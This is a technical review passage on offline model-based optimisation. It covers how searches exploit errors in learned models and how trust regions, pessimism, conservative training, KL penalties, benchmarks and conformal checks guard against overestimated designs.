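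Other recent work also finds mostly optimistic errors. In the video game Pong, *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (2026) compared one policy's predicted and real scores over 48 random seeds, and the simulator never underestimated the score. A search for high predictions should produce this pattern, but other causes could too. *GroundedDream* (2026) reports that two learned simulators of robot tasks overestimated how often policies succeed, especially weaker policies. It notes that a simulator trained mainly on successful demonstrations can keep overestimating success when a policy departs from them.

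A simulator will almost inevitably rank some policies differently from reality. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) considers all policies whose behaviour may change over time. It proves that some pair of them has one policy scoring higher in the simulator and the other scoring higher in reality, unless the two rankings are identical or all the policies score the same in one of the two. The theorem doesn't show how much worse the policy favoured by the simulator is in reality, or whether training would ever find such a pair.

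Making the simulator more accurate doesn't always help either. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, fine-tuned 18 copies of a published simulator for a four-legged robot. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original, one step and eight steps ahead. Policies trained in the original could walk, but 13 of the 18 copies produced policies that failed. The test took place in a conventional physics simulation that Singh built by hand, not on a real robot.

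## Methods that restrain the search or lower the predictions

Improving a model's average accuracy does not reliably improve the inputs that a search chooses. Many methods therefore leave the model's errors in place and try to keep the search away from them. Some forbid inputs that look unlike the training data, and others lower the predictions for such inputs.

### Trust regions

A trust region is a set of inputs, close to the training data, that the search may not leave. The simplest version limits each variable to its range in the data, but this still allows combinations of ordinary values that never occur together. More careful versions use the data to rule out unusual combinations:

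- The convex hull allows any weighted average of the training inputs. If the data form a ring, it also allows the empty middle.
- A one-class support vector machine places a bell-shaped bump on each of a selected set of training inputs. It allows an input if the weighted sum of the bumps there exceeds a threshold.
- Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the data vary most. The search may move along these directions, but hardly at all in the others.
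- An isolation forest consists of trees that split the data at random values of random features. A few splits usually separate an unusual input from the rest, while an input in a crowded area takes many. The search may choose only inputs that take more than a set number of splits in every tree.

Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues (2022), in *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization*, compared these four regions and two others. One limits the distance to the nearest good training point. The other limits the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the centre of the data in standard deviations, allowing for correlations. The winemaker's wine with high acidity and high pH is 40 standard deviations from the centre by this measure, while a wine with equally high acidity and low pH is 2 away.

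As in the earlier tests, a linear regression, a random forest and a neural network were each trained on 1,000 noisy points around a known minimum, and the search minimised the model's prediction. With three models, seven functions of two to ten variables, and ten data sets per function, there were 210 searches for each type of region.

| Trust region | Share of the excess over the true minimum removed | Reduction in the prediction error at the chosen input | Searches with a better / worse result than without a region |
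|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 73% | 82% | 194 / 15 |
| One-class support vector machine | 64% | 75% | 177 / 26 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58% | 63% | 173 / 30 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 46% | 52% | 159 / 36 |
| Convex hull | 44% | 50% | 146 / 36 |
| Principal components | 21% | 23% | 95 / 74 |

The figures for the support vector machine come from a fast approximate solver. An exact solver often ran for the full hour that Shi and colleagues allowed, while most searches with an isolation forest on a four-variable function took under two seconds.

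Principal components did badly partly because Shi and colleagues kept all but one of them, so the region blocked movement in only one direction and set no limit on distance in the others.

A trust region can prevent a disastrous choice of input, but it can't make a poor model useful. The linear regressions explained almost none of the variance in these seven functions. Even when an isolation forest restricted the search, they led, on average, to a better input than the best-looking training point on only one function. The random forests, which explained 15% to 45% of the variance, did so on six and tied on the seventh.

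All these regions rely on the model being accurate near the data. They are defined only by the inputs, so they can't exclude a familiar input whose outcome the model overestimates. The grower who searches only between doses of 0 and 1 stays inside every reasonable trust region, but her line still overestimates the gain at the recommended dose.

### Pessimism

A trust region either includes an input or excludes it. Pessimistic methods instead rank inputs by a lower bound on their value, so an input with an uncertain prediction can still be chosen if the prediction is high enough.

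Suppose the prediction at each input x is within u(x) of the true value. Let $x_p$ be the input with the highest value of $\hat f(x)-u(x)$, and let z be any other allowed input. Then

$$f(x_p)\;\ge\;\hat f(x_p)-u(x_p)\;\ge\;\hat f(z)-u(z)\;\ge\;f(z)-2u(z).$$

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because $x_p$ has the highest lower bound. If z is the best available input x*, the inequality says that the regret is at most 2u(x*). Maximising the prediction itself gives a weaker guarantee, because the regret can then be as large as

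$$u(x^*)+u(\hat x),$$

where $\hat x$ is the input with the highest prediction. The search may well choose an $\hat x$ where the model knows almost nothing and $u(\hat x)$ is huge. With pessimism, the uncertainty at the chosen input drops out of the guarantee.

Because z can be any input, the pessimistic choice is also at least nearly as good as every input where u is small. If the measurements have no noise and u is zero at the measured designs, the pessimistic choice is at least as good as the best design in the data.

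Suppose the grower knows that her line is off by at most 1/6 for doses x up to 1, and that this limit rises by 3 for each unit of dose beyond 1. Her lower bound is then x for doses up to 1 and 3 − 2x for higher doses. It peaks at x = 1, which is the best dose. Her regret is guaranteed to be at most 1/3 if she maximises the lower bound, compared with 6.33 for plain maximisation. The actual regrets are 0 and 4, respectively.

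She can also report the lower bound, which is 1 at the chosen dose. This lets her promise a gain of at least 1, where the line alone predicts 1.17. The promise holds even though she searched for the best dose, because the limit on the error holds at every input at once. A separate 95% interval for each input would not be enough. With 100 options and independent normal noise, intervals have to extend about 3.48 standard deviations on either side of the estimate to all hold together with 95% confidence, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary 95% interval.

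Pessimism subtracts u from each prediction. This changes which input the search returns only if u varies between inputs, because a constant u lowers every prediction equally.

### Errors in the uncertainty estimate

Nobody gives the engineer u. She has to estimate it, usually from the same data as the model, and a search can exploit mistakes in this estimate as well. Write û for the estimate and s(x) for the amount by which the true error at x exceeds it, or zero if it doesn't. The same steps as before then give a regret of at most

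$$2\hat u(x^*)+s(x^*)+s(x_p).$$

The last term is evaluated at the chosen input, so the problem remains, but it is smaller. The search now gains only from overestimates that the uncertainty estimate misses.

Whether that helps depends on which errors the estimate can detect. A common estimate is the spread of predictions in an ensemble, a group of models fitted with different random starting values or different samples of the data. The grower gets the same straight line whichever half of her noiseless data she uses, so the spread at a dose of 3 is zero, although the error is 6.17. The spread can reveal errors that differ between the models, but not an error that they all share because they have the same form.

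Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) note in their review, *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, that uncertainty estimates from neural networks can be less reliable than those from Gaussian processes, statistical models that treat the whole unknown function as random. But the computing time for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of data points, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long. Its uncertainty estimates also depend on assumptions about how smooth the function is.

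Another option is to make the estimate depend directly on distance from the data. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) propose one such method, SPADE, in *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization*. A generative network produces many possible outcomes for each input, and the search maximises their mean minus their standard deviation. During training, a penalty applies when the mean for an input is too far above the average outcome of its ten nearest neighbours, or when the standard deviation is below a minimum that grows with the logarithm of the distance to the tenth-nearest neighbour.

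However, SPADE calculates this penalty on designs from the training data, some of which are merely more isolated than others. The penalty's effect on a design far from all of them depends on how the network extrapolates. Yang and colleagues prove a link between the penalty and a preference for well-covered inputs, but they present this result as motivation for the method, not as a justification of the full algorithm's behaviour.

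The objection is correct that estimated pessimism carries no guarantee, but the estimate can still be useful. If û is large for most of the inputs that the model badly overrates, the search has far fewer opportunities to go wrong. An engineer can also set a minimum for û by hand that rises with distance from the data and that no fitted model can override.

### Conservative training

Pessimism subtracts something from a finished model. Conservative training instead teaches the model to give low predictions to the inputs that a search would find. In conservative objective models, which Trabucco and colleagues introduced in 2021, each training step goes as follows:

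1. Take a design from the data.
2. Starting there, run 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current model. The end point is a design that the model may be overrating.
3. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the squared error on the data, lower the prediction at the end point, and raise the prediction at the original design.

With μ for the distribution of end points and D for the data, the loss is

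$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(\hat f(x)-y)^2\big]+\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\hat f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{D}[\hat f(x)]\big).$$

After training, the search starts from the best design in the data, takes the same number of ascent steps as in training, and returns the last point. It therefore stays roughly within the region where training lowered the predictions.

A simplified case shows how far the predictions move. Suppose the network can set every prediction separately, and keep the end points fixed. If a design is v times as common among the end points as in the data, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives a prediction of

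$$\hat f(x)=\bar y(x)-\alpha\,(v(x)-1),$$

where $\bar y$ is the average measured outcome for that design. With α = 0.1, the method lowers the prediction by 1.9 for a design that is 20 times as common among the end points, and raises it by 0.1 for a design that the ascent never reaches. The correction thus grows with the density ratio between the search and the data. It makes the model safer to search but worse at forecasting ordinary designs.

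If α is too small, the model still overestimates the end points, and if it is too large, the search does not move away from the data. Trabucco and colleagues therefore adjust α during training so that the average prediction at the end points exceeds the average on the data by at most a fixed amount τ. They put all outcomes on a common scale and use τ = 0.5 for every task with continuous inputs and τ = 2 for every task with discrete inputs. They prove that, under several assumptions, the model does not overestimate unfamiliar inputs close to the data.

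Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques*, object that this protection is local, because a few steps of gradient ascent reach only a small part of the region outside the data. A longer search, or one that jumps instead of climbing, may find designs that the model overrates and that training did not cover. They propose an additional penalty that works with many methods. It limits how much the model's average prediction can change under small changes to the network's weights, and it improved results by up to 9.6%. Their argument assumes that some small change to the weights would turn the model into the true function. That is false for the grower's straight-line model, because changing a line's slope and height cannot make it a curve.

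Invariant representation learning also trains the model on the search's own inputs. One part of the model turns an input into features, and another part predicts the outcome from them. Training pushes the features of optimised designs to have the same distribution as those of designs in the data, so that the predicting part receives familiar features. But designs with similar features can have different outcomes. If the features for a dose of 3 match those for a dose of 1, the model will predict the same gain for both. In a comparison of 25 methods by Qian and colleagues, a method based on this idea had an average rank of 14.1, behind conservative objective models at 10.3.

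### Generative models and retraining

A generative method learns what the designs in the data look like and produces new ones of the same kind. Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Design-Bench*, describe several. One of them, conditioning by adaptive sampling, fits a generative model p₀ to the designs in the data and then repeats these steps:

1. Draw designs from the current generative model, which is p₀ in the first round.
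2. Weight each design by the estimated probability that its outcome exceeds a chosen threshold.
3. Multiply this weight by how much more likely the design is under p₀ than under the current generative model.
4. Fit the generative model again, using the weighted designs.

Step 3 prevents each round from building on the shift of the round before, which could let the designs drift arbitrarily far. The target is the distribution of designs from p₀ that exceed the threshold according to the fitted model. If 1% of designs from p₀ exceed it, the density ratio of the target to p₀ can't be more than 100. With a higher threshold that only one design in a million exceeds, the limit rises to a million.

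This limit assumes that p₀ describes the data well. If p₀ gives too much probability to impossible proteins or unstable robots, the method will produce them. Trabucco and colleagues found that simpler methods without a generative model did about as well on half of their tasks, which led them to suspect that generative models often fail to capture high-dimensional data precisely enough for optimisation.

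The fitted model's predictions also become less reliable as the designs move. Autofocusing therefore refits the model in every round, weighting each training point by its density ratio under the current generative model. If the search has moved to doses near 1, the grower might give weight only to her data between 0.9 and 1. The slope of her line then falls from 1 to 0.1, and the predicted gain at a dose of 3 falls from 3.17 to 1.20. That is a large improvement, but the true gain is −3. Reweighting improves the model's fit to the data nearest the search but adds no information beyond the data. It also leaves fewer effective data points, so the refitted model is noisier. Trabucco and colleagues found that adding autofocusing lowered the average score on six of eight tasks, though often by less than the variation between runs.

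Model inversion networks learn to produce a design from an outcome, the reverse of the usual direction, and the user then requests a high outcome. Yang and colleagues point out that this mapping is hard to learn because many designs can share an outcome. Requesting a better outcome than any in the data is also extrapolation, with the outcome as the input.

### KL penalties and early stopping

Developers who train language models usually restrain the search with a KL penalty, λ times the KL divergence K from the starting distribution P₀. The inequality that limits how much a search of strength K can gain also explains what this penalty achieves. Applied to the model's error divided by λ, it gives

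$$\mathbb{E}_Q[f]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_Q[\hat f]-\lambda K-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\!\left[e^{(\hat f-f)/\lambda}\right].$$

The last term doesn't depend on the policy Q, so maximising the penalised prediction maximises a lower bound on the average true value. A KL penalty is therefore a form of pessimism. If the errors under P₀ are normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the last term is σ²/(2λ). With σ = 0.5 and λ = 0.25, a policy with a predicted reward of 3 and a KL divergence of 4 nats has an average true value of at least 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5.

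The bound is weak because rare, large errors can dominate its exponential term. Suppose the model is right about every answer except one in a million, which it overrates by 5. With λ = 0.25, this lowers the bound by 1.55, but a test set of 10,000 answers would almost certainly contain no such error. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the last term is infinite and the bound is useless. The KL penalty is also a crude measure of risk, because it counts harmless changes of wording too.

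Early stopping limits the number of steps in the search. It needs no extra components, but someone has to know when to stop. If the grower starts at a dose of 0.5 and increases it by 0.05 in each step, ten steps take her to the best dose and fifty take her to the worst. Her predicted gain rises by 0.05 with every step, so she cannot tell from the predictions that she should stop at the tenth. In the reward-model experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty acted much like early stopping. It kept the policy from moving as far but did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence.

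### Plain gradient ascent on Design-Bench

Most researchers use a shared benchmark, Design-Bench, to test whether these restraints do more good than harm. Its original version has eight tasks, which include designing superconducting materials, DNA sequences that bind a protein, and the body shapes of two simulated four-legged robots, Ant and D'Kitty.

For all but one of the tasks, Trabucco and colleagues hide the best designs. In TF Bind 8, for example, a method sees only the worse-binding half of all DNA sequences with eight letters. It proposes 128 designs, and an evaluator called the oracle assigns each one a value. The oracle is a table of laboratory measurements for the DNA tasks, a physics simulation for the robots and a second fitted model for the superconductors. (An oracle of that kind can have errors of its own.) The score is

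$$\frac{y-y_{\min}}{y_{\max}-y_{\min}},$$

where y is the value of the best of the 128 designs, and the minimum and maximum come from the full data set, including any hidden part. If the full data run from 0 to 200 and the best visible design is worth 80, that design scores 0.4. A proposal worth 110 scores 0.55, and one better than everything in the full data scores above 1. The published figures are averages over eight runs.

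Plain gradient ascent starts from the 128 best visible designs and takes 200 steps on an ordinary neural network. In the original results, it beat the best visible design on four tasks and fell short of it on the other four. It scored 0.977 on TF Bind 8, where the best visible design scores 0.439. On Ant the search made things worse, scoring 0.293 when the best of its starting designs scored 0.565. Trabucco and colleagues also found that the results depend on the number of steps and the scaling of the inputs.

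One variant maximised the average prediction of five networks, and another maximised the lowest. Both did much better than a single network in a drug-design task, scoring about 0.65 compared with 0.31. Maximising the lowest prediction was not consistently better than maximising the average, so the benefit seems to come mostly from averaging out the networks' individual errors rather than from pessimism.

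### Recent results and the order of the methods

UGTL, a method proposed by Qian and colleagues, has the best average rank in their own comparison. It learns from plausible improvement paths. Each path starts from one of the worst 20% of designs and moves between measured designs that are close together. It favours moves in the direction in which an ensemble's average prediction rises, but less strongly where the ensemble's models disagree in their predictions. A generative model then learns to continue such paths. To choose the final 128 designs, UGTL divides the most promising candidates into 128 groups and takes the candidate with the highest prediction from each group.

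The table shows some of the scores. CMA-ES is an evolutionary search that repeatedly samples designs from a normal distribution and refits the distribution to the samples with the highest predictions.

| Method | Ant | D'Kitty | Superconductor | TF Bind 8 | TF Bind 10 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best visible design | 0.565 | 0.884 | 0.400 | 0.439 | 0.467 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.273 | 0.853 | 0.510 | 0.969 | 0.646 | 12.0 |
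| Gradient ascent, ensemble average | 0.306 | 0.875 | 0.508 | 0.985 | 0.633 | 11.8 |
| CMA-ES | 1.712 | 0.725 | 0.463 | 0.944 | 0.641 | 12.2 |
| Adaptive sampling | 0.846 | 0.896 | 0.421 | 0.921 | 0.630 | 16.7 |
| Conservative objective models | 0.916 | 0.949 | 0.460 | 0.953 | 0.644 | 10.3 |
| Learning to rank | 0.920 | 0.958 | 0.509 | 0.977 | 0.655 | 4.8 |
| UGTL | 0.958 | 0.955 | 0.535 | 0.956 | 0.674 | 3.1 |

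The ranking of the methods changes from task to task. CMA-ES comes first on Ant and 23rd on D'Kitty, although both tasks involve designing the shape of a four-legged robot. Its Ant score also has a standard deviation of 0.754 between runs. Gradient ascent on the ensemble average comes first on TF Bind 8 and 20th on Ant. UGTL is first on two tasks, third on two and tied for seventh on TF Bind 8, so its average rank comes more from consistency than from winning tasks. Learning to rank is also consistent, placing eighth or better on every task.

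Some of the ranks also depend on tiny differences. On TF Bind 10, UGTL leads the runner-up by 0.001, while its scores have a standard deviation of 0.044 between runs.

Restraint helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Conservative objective models more than triple the score of plain gradient ascent on Ant, but they do worse on Superconductor and slightly worse on TF Bind 8. The visible data in TF Bind 8 contain half of all possible sequences, so a search can't go far from them and restraint is less useful.

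SPADE has an average rank of 2.8 among 24 methods on six tasks in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, though on TF Bind 8 it only matches plain gradient ascent, with a score of 0.923. Its rank doesn't show whether it is better than UGTL, because each method is missing from the other's comparison. The two comparisons also give different results for methods they share. PGS, which learns a policy for improving designs, has an average rank of 14.6 in SPADE's comparison and 8.0 in UGTL's, and its Ant score is 0.715 in one and 0.949 in the other. The comparisons also use different versions of TF Bind 10, since the best visible design has a different score in each.

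Yang and colleagues also tested SPADE without its penalty for distance from the data. The scores fell on all six tasks, but only by 0.008 to 0.040. The search still subtracted the standard deviation, so this test measures what the distance penalty adds to that restraint.

An engineer can't tell from these averages which method will work best on a new problem, or from any of the scores how strong a restraint that problem needs. The methods that do consistently well are a reasonable place to start, and plain gradient ascent on an ensemble is a useful comparison that takes little compute.

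### New measurements between rounds

All the methods so far work with a fixed data set. If the engineer can make and measure some of the chosen designs, she can add the results to the data, refit the model and search again. This changes the data instead of restraining the search, adding measurements in regions that the search reaches but further random draws from P rarely would.

Active learning means letting a model guide the collection of data. Its best-known version is Bayesian optimisation, which uses a model with an uncertainty estimate, often a Gaussian process, to decide what to measure next. Kim and colleagues explain that such methods look for inputs that are both promising and uncertain, while methods for fixed data tend to avoid uncertain ones.

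One common rule is to measure the input $x_o$ with the highest *upper* bound, $\hat f(x)+u(x)$. If the bounds hold everywhere, then

$$f(x^*)\;\le\;\hat f(x^*)+u(x^*)\;\le\;\hat f(x_o)+u(x_o)\;\le\;f(x_o)+2u(x_o).$$

The regret is therefore at most twice the uncertainty at the input the engineer measures. The engineer can choose badly only where the uncertainty is large, and measuring that input reduces the uncertainty. The grower could try a dose of 3 on one small plot, lose a little of her crop and learn that her line is wrong there.

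The same optimism is dangerous if no measurement follows. If the grower applied the rule once and treated her whole farm, she would lose the protection of testing on a small plot first. It makes sense to be optimistic when choosing experiments and pessimistic when making the final decision. Kim and colleagues describe a similar approach, in which the engineer spends her budget on informative measurements and then makes the final choice using a method for fixed data.

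One round of measuring new designs and refitting the model may not be enough, because the refitted model can have new errors elsewhere. This happened when researchers retrained image classifiers on adversarial images that they had misclassified. Each round of protein experiments also takes time and money, and some designs are too dangerous to try. If a laboratory test measures the wrong property, more rounds will make the search better at improving that property rather than the one the engineer wants.

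### Restraint and novelty

The main objection to restraint is that the best designs may lie outside the data. Trabucco and colleagues call this conflict between restraining the search and finding the best designs one of the core challenges of the field.

Restraint does not rule out improvement, though. UGTL's proposals beat the best visible design on all five tasks.

Shi and colleagues also tested searches for an optimum outside the data by removing all the training points near the true minimum. With an isolation forest as the trust region, the search using the neural network still found better inputs than the best-looking training point on six of the seven functions. On one of them, where the minimum is 0, the search reached an average value of 162, compared with 334 for that training point and 5,059 for the search without a trust region. However, the remaining data surrounded the removed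 region, so the test did not require the search to go beyond the edge of the data. The hidden designs in Design-Bench likewise come from the same sources as the visible ones.

Pessimism may miss a much better design when reaching it requires a more radical change. Its guarantee limits the regret only to 2u(x*), which is large if the best input lies where the model has almost no information. But no other use of the same data removes the risk. If the prediction for a design is 10 and the error could be as large as 8, the data are consistent with a true value of either 2 or 18. An engineer who can test a hundred such designs cheaply may be glad to try it, since one success can make up for many failures. If she can build only one, and a familiar design is sure to be worth 9, choosing the new one is a gamble that could leave her 7 worse off.

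## How to check a predicted optimum before relying on it

An engineer who can build only one design should first check whether its predicted performance is wrong. The prediction may be too high because the search favoured designs that measurement errors made look better than they are, because the model extrapolates badly, or because the relation between input and outcome has changed since the data were collected. Each of the usual checks detects only some of these errors.

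| Check | Selection among noisy estimates | Extrapolation error | Changed relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model, fitted to independent data | Yes | Only if the models don't share the error | No |
| Holding out the highest-valued data | No | Yes, just beyond the remaining data | No |
| Classifier that separates training inputs from chosen ones | No | Shows the shift but not the error | No |
| Conformal prediction with density-ratio weights | Yes | Yes, where P has some probability | No |
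| Measuring the chosen inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the conditions of use |

### A second estimate

An independent estimate of the chosen input removes the bias that selection introduces. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that if an engineer has two sets of estimates and one is more precise, using the more precise set to choose gives a better design, while using it to judge the chosen design gives a better forecast.

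This check misses extrapolation errors that both models share. The grower gets the same straight line from either half of her data, so the second model should differ in form as well as in data. If she fits a random forest to the second half, it predicts a gain of about 1 at a dose of 3, while her line predicts 3.17. She can infer from the disagreement that at least one model is wrong at that dose, and in fact both are, because the true gain is −3.

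A second model may rank a search's designs quite differently from the model that guided the search. In *Leveraging generative hallucination and biophysics-informed modeling for unified biomolecular sequence-structure co-design* (2026), a search designed molecules to score well under Boltz-2, a model that predicts the structures of molecular complexes, and a second structure predictor then rescored them. Among designs for the same target, the two rankings agreed moderately for DNA aptamers (short strands that bind a target molecule) and weakly for proteins. For RNA aptamers, the agreement was indistinguishable from zero. This doesn't prove that the RNA designs are bad, because many had Boltz-2 scores close to the maximum, leaving little difference to rank them by. The study recommends reporting both scores and treats neither predictor as the truth.

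### Holding out the best data

A random split tests a model on inputs like those it was fitted to. To imitate a search, the engineer can instead hide the highest-valued part of the data, fit the model to the rest, and test it on the hidden part.

This works well for the grower. The half of her data with the highest gains has doses above 0.5. A line fitted to the lower doses, 0.04 + 1.5x, has a typical error of only 0.019 on those doses. On the hidden half, it overestimates the gain by 0.25 on average, and by 0.54 at a dose of 1. A random split would have shown errors that average zero. The grower learns that her line climbs too steeply beyond its data, but she can't tell how wrong it is at a dose of 3.

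Noise can bias the test. Suppose all designs are equally good and their measurements differ only by normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The top half of the measurements will be about 0.8 too high on average, and the bottom half about 0.8 too low. A model fitted to the bottom half will then seem to underestimate the top half by about 1.6, which could mask a real tendency to overestimate. If each design has two measurements, the engineer can use one to decide which designs to hide and the other for fitting and testing.

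A hold-out by value still measures an average, whereas the search returns the input that the model ranks highest. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, studied how much this matters on three tasks in which the true value of every candidate is on record. The largest task consists of 15,625 neural-network architectures and their accuracy at classifying images. They fitted 432 models, half to random candidates and half to candidates with below-median values, and repeatedly used each model to pick the best of 100 random candidates. On the two smaller tasks, the share of variance that a model explained across the candidates was a fair guide to its regret, with rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.80 in absolute value. On the architectures, the correlation was only 0.38 for models fitted to random candidates and 0.33 for models fitted to below-median candidates.

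### Detecting a shift with a classifier

Damani, Brookes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the training set*, propose a check that needs no outcomes at all. The engineer runs her search many times, mixes the chosen inputs with an equal number of training inputs, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If p(x) and q(x) are the densities of the two groups, the best possible classifier gives x a probability of

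$$\rho(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

of being a chosen input. The density ratio is therefore ρ/(1 − ρ). An input with a probability of 50% has a ratio of 1, and one with a probability of 95% has a ratio of 19.

Damani and colleagues tried the method on the protein shell of a virus used in gene therapy. They made and measured proteins from every stage of their searches, including late stages that an engineer would normally have no reason to test. The model had low error on held-out training data, but its error rose along with its predictions as the searches progressed, and most of the late designs failed basic requirements for a working protein. The classifier detected the shift, so an engineer could have excluded designs with classifier scores above some cutoff. An engineer willing to take more risk could test a few designs from each range of scores.

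A high density ratio is a warning, but it doesn't measure the error. A classifier would easily separate a dose of 3 from doses between 0 and 1, even if the grower's fitted quadratic were exactly right at 3. In the example with two equally good tomato varieties, the winner's prediction is too high even though there is no shift to detect.

The ratio also depends on how often the search returns an input, which doesn't directly affect the model's error there. Damani and colleagues would expect the error to follow 1/p(x), which is harder to estimate than the ratio, but they argue that the two measures mostly rank nearby designs in the same order. When the two groups of inputs don't overlap at all, the true ratio is infinite for every chosen input, so any ranking the classifier produces depends on the classifier's form.

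### Conformal prediction under feedback covariate shift

Fannjiang and colleagues use density ratios to construct a set of plausible outcomes for a chosen input. Their method modifies ordinary conformal prediction, which applies when the new input is a draw from P. To decide whether a value y is a plausible outcome for the new input, ordinary conformal prediction goes as follows:

1. Add the new input to the n data points, with y as its outcome.
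2. Leave out each of the n + 1 points in turn, fit the model to the other n, and record the absolute error on the point left out. This error is the point's score.
3. Keep y if the new point's score is no higher than the 90% quantile of all the scores.

The user repeats this for every value of y on a fine grid. The values that are kept form the set, which is usually an interval. If y is the true outcome, the n + 1 points are exchangeable, so the new point's score is equally likely to have any rank. The procedure therefore keeps the true outcome at least 90% of the time.

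After a search, the new point is no longer exchangeable with the others, and the scores need weights. Write v(x; D) for the density ratio at x when the search uses the data set D. The weights are

$$w_i \propto v\big(x_i;\,D_{-i}\cup\{(x_{\text{new}},y)\}\big),\qquad w_{\text{new}}\propto v(x_{\text{new}};\,D),$$

where $D_{-i}$ is the training data without point i, and the weights add up to 1. To weight a training point, one imagines that it and the new point had swapped places. The new point was in the training data, and the search, guided by a model fitted to those data, returned $x_i$. The weight is large if that search would have been much more likely than P to produce $x_i$, and zero if it could never have done so.

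If y is the true outcome, $w_i$ is the probability that the search returned point i, as judged by someone who sees all n + 1 points but not their order. Step 3 therefore works again with a weighted quantile, which is the smallest score such that the points with scores at or below it hold at least 90% of the weight.

With 384 data points and 111 values of y, applying the method directly requires fitting 385 × 111 = 42,735 models. For linear regression with a standard penalty on large coefficients, 385 fits are enough because the prediction at a left-out point is a linear function of y.

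If data are plentiful, the engineer can avoid refitting by using one part of the data for the model and the search, and the other part for the scores. The weights then no longer depend on y, and the interval is the prediction plus or minus a single number. Suppose there are 99 held-out points, all with a density ratio of 1. If the chosen input also has a ratio of 1, the number for a 90% interval is the 90th smallest of the 99 errors. If its ratio is 9, the number is the 98th smallest. If its ratio is above 11, the held-out points together have less than 90% of the weight, so the interval includes every possible outcome.

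### Coverage and width for designed proteins

Fannjiang and colleagues tested the full method on the 8,192 fluorescent proteins with a target coverage of 90%, using 96, 192 or 384 training variants and search strengths λ from 0 to 6. They ran 2,000 trials for each combination, each with a new training set and one designed protein, and added simulated measurement noise.

At the blue wavelength, coverage stayed close to the target, with a maximum of 92.4% at 96 training variants and λ = 6, so the intervals were not much wider than necessary. They narrowed with more data and widened with a stronger search. At λ = 4 with 96 variants, and at λ = 6 with 96 or 192, many intervals covered the entire range of brightness in the data. The guarantee still holds in those cases, but the engineer learns only that the data can't support such a strong search.

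The intervals can also help her decide how strong to make the search. At the red wavelength, the average prediction kept rising with λ, but beyond λ = 2, fewer designs had an interval entirely above the brightness of mKate2, one of the two parent proteins. At the blue wavelength, the share of such designs rose up to λ = 6. Someone who looked only at the predictions would have chosen a strong search in both cases.

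The simpler weights for ordinary covariate shift often gave wider intervals, and they come with no guarantee here. The two kinds of interval were more similar when the search was weak or the training set was large.

### When the search leaves P

The guarantee requires that the search never return an input to which P gives no probability, whatever the training data. The grower's wide search violates this condition. The density ratio at a dose of 3 is infinite, so that dose gets all the weight and the method can't exclude any outcome. Replacing the infinite ratio with a finite estimate would be more dangerous, because the resulting interval would look normal but have no guarantee.

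Even if a search meets the condition, the interval can be useless. If a search always returned the variant with the highest prediction out of 8,192, that variant would usually have all the weight, so the interval would again include every value.

In a second experiment, Fannjiang and colleagues trained a network on about 7.5 million variants of a viral shell protein and used another 10,000 for the scores. In this version of the method, an interval can be infinite only if the chosen input has more than 10% of the total weight. If the density ratios of the 10,000 points average 1, the chosen input's ratio must be above about 1,100. Coverage stayed very close to 90% at every search strength from 1 to 7. Infinite intervals became more common as the search strengthened, from almost none at strengths up to 4 to more than 17% at a strength of 7.

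Leaving out the weights avoids infinite intervals but loses the guarantee. Ma and Zhao used 120 measurements of random candidates to set ordinary conformal lower limits, which the true value should fall below at most 20% of the time. The limits worked for random candidates, but for candidates the models chose, the true value fell below the limit in up to 99% of cases.

The weighted guarantee also holds only on average over the designs the search might return. If the engineer computes intervals for a hundred designs and builds the one with the highest lower limit, she has made another selection, which the 90% guarantee doesn't cover. The same applies if she compares several values of λ and picks the one with the best-looking intervals.

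### Choosing between design procedures

*Reliable Algorithm Selection for Machine Learning-Guided Design* (Fannjiang and Park, 2025) gives a method for choosing between whole procedures instead of individual designs. The engineer lists the procedures she would consider, such as the same search run at 101 different strengths. She also defines success, for example as an average true value of at least τ across a procedure's designs, or as at least 10% of those designs beating the natural protein.

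For each procedure, the method estimates the average true value of its designs from N designs $x'_j$ without outcomes and n held-out data points $(x_i, y_i)$:

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat f(x'_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}v(x_i)\,\big(y_i-\hat f(x_i)\big).$$

The first term is the average prediction. The second corrects for the model's average error, weighting each held-out point by its density ratio. The method then tests whether the estimate is far enough above τ, and the required margin grows with the number of procedures on the list. For 101 procedures and a 10% risk of error, the estimate must exceed τ by about 3.1 standard errors.

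Suppose a procedure's designs have an average prediction of 1.4 and the model overestimates by 0.5 on the weighted data, which gives an estimate of 0.9. If the standard error is 0.1, the procedure passes for τ = 0.5, where the margin is 4 standard errors, but not for τ = 0.7, where it is 2. If the density ratios are known, there is at least a 90% chance that every procedure that passes is a success. A strong search has very uneven density ratios and therefore a large standard error, so it tends to fail the test even when its predictions are high. If no procedure passes, the method returns an empty list.

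Fannjiang and Park tested this on the protein GB1, using measurements of all 160,000 variants at four positions. The outcome is on a log scale, where the natural protein scores 0 and the average training variant scores −4.8. They wanted procedures whose designs averaged at least τ, for values of τ from 0 to 1.5. For most values of τ, judging by predictions alone meant selecting at least one unsuccessful procedure in every trial. The new method did so in less than 10% of trials at every τ, although its model was trained on only half the data because the rest was held out. It always selected a procedure over a wide range of τ, but did so less often above τ = 1. An alternative based on conformal prediction never selected anything.

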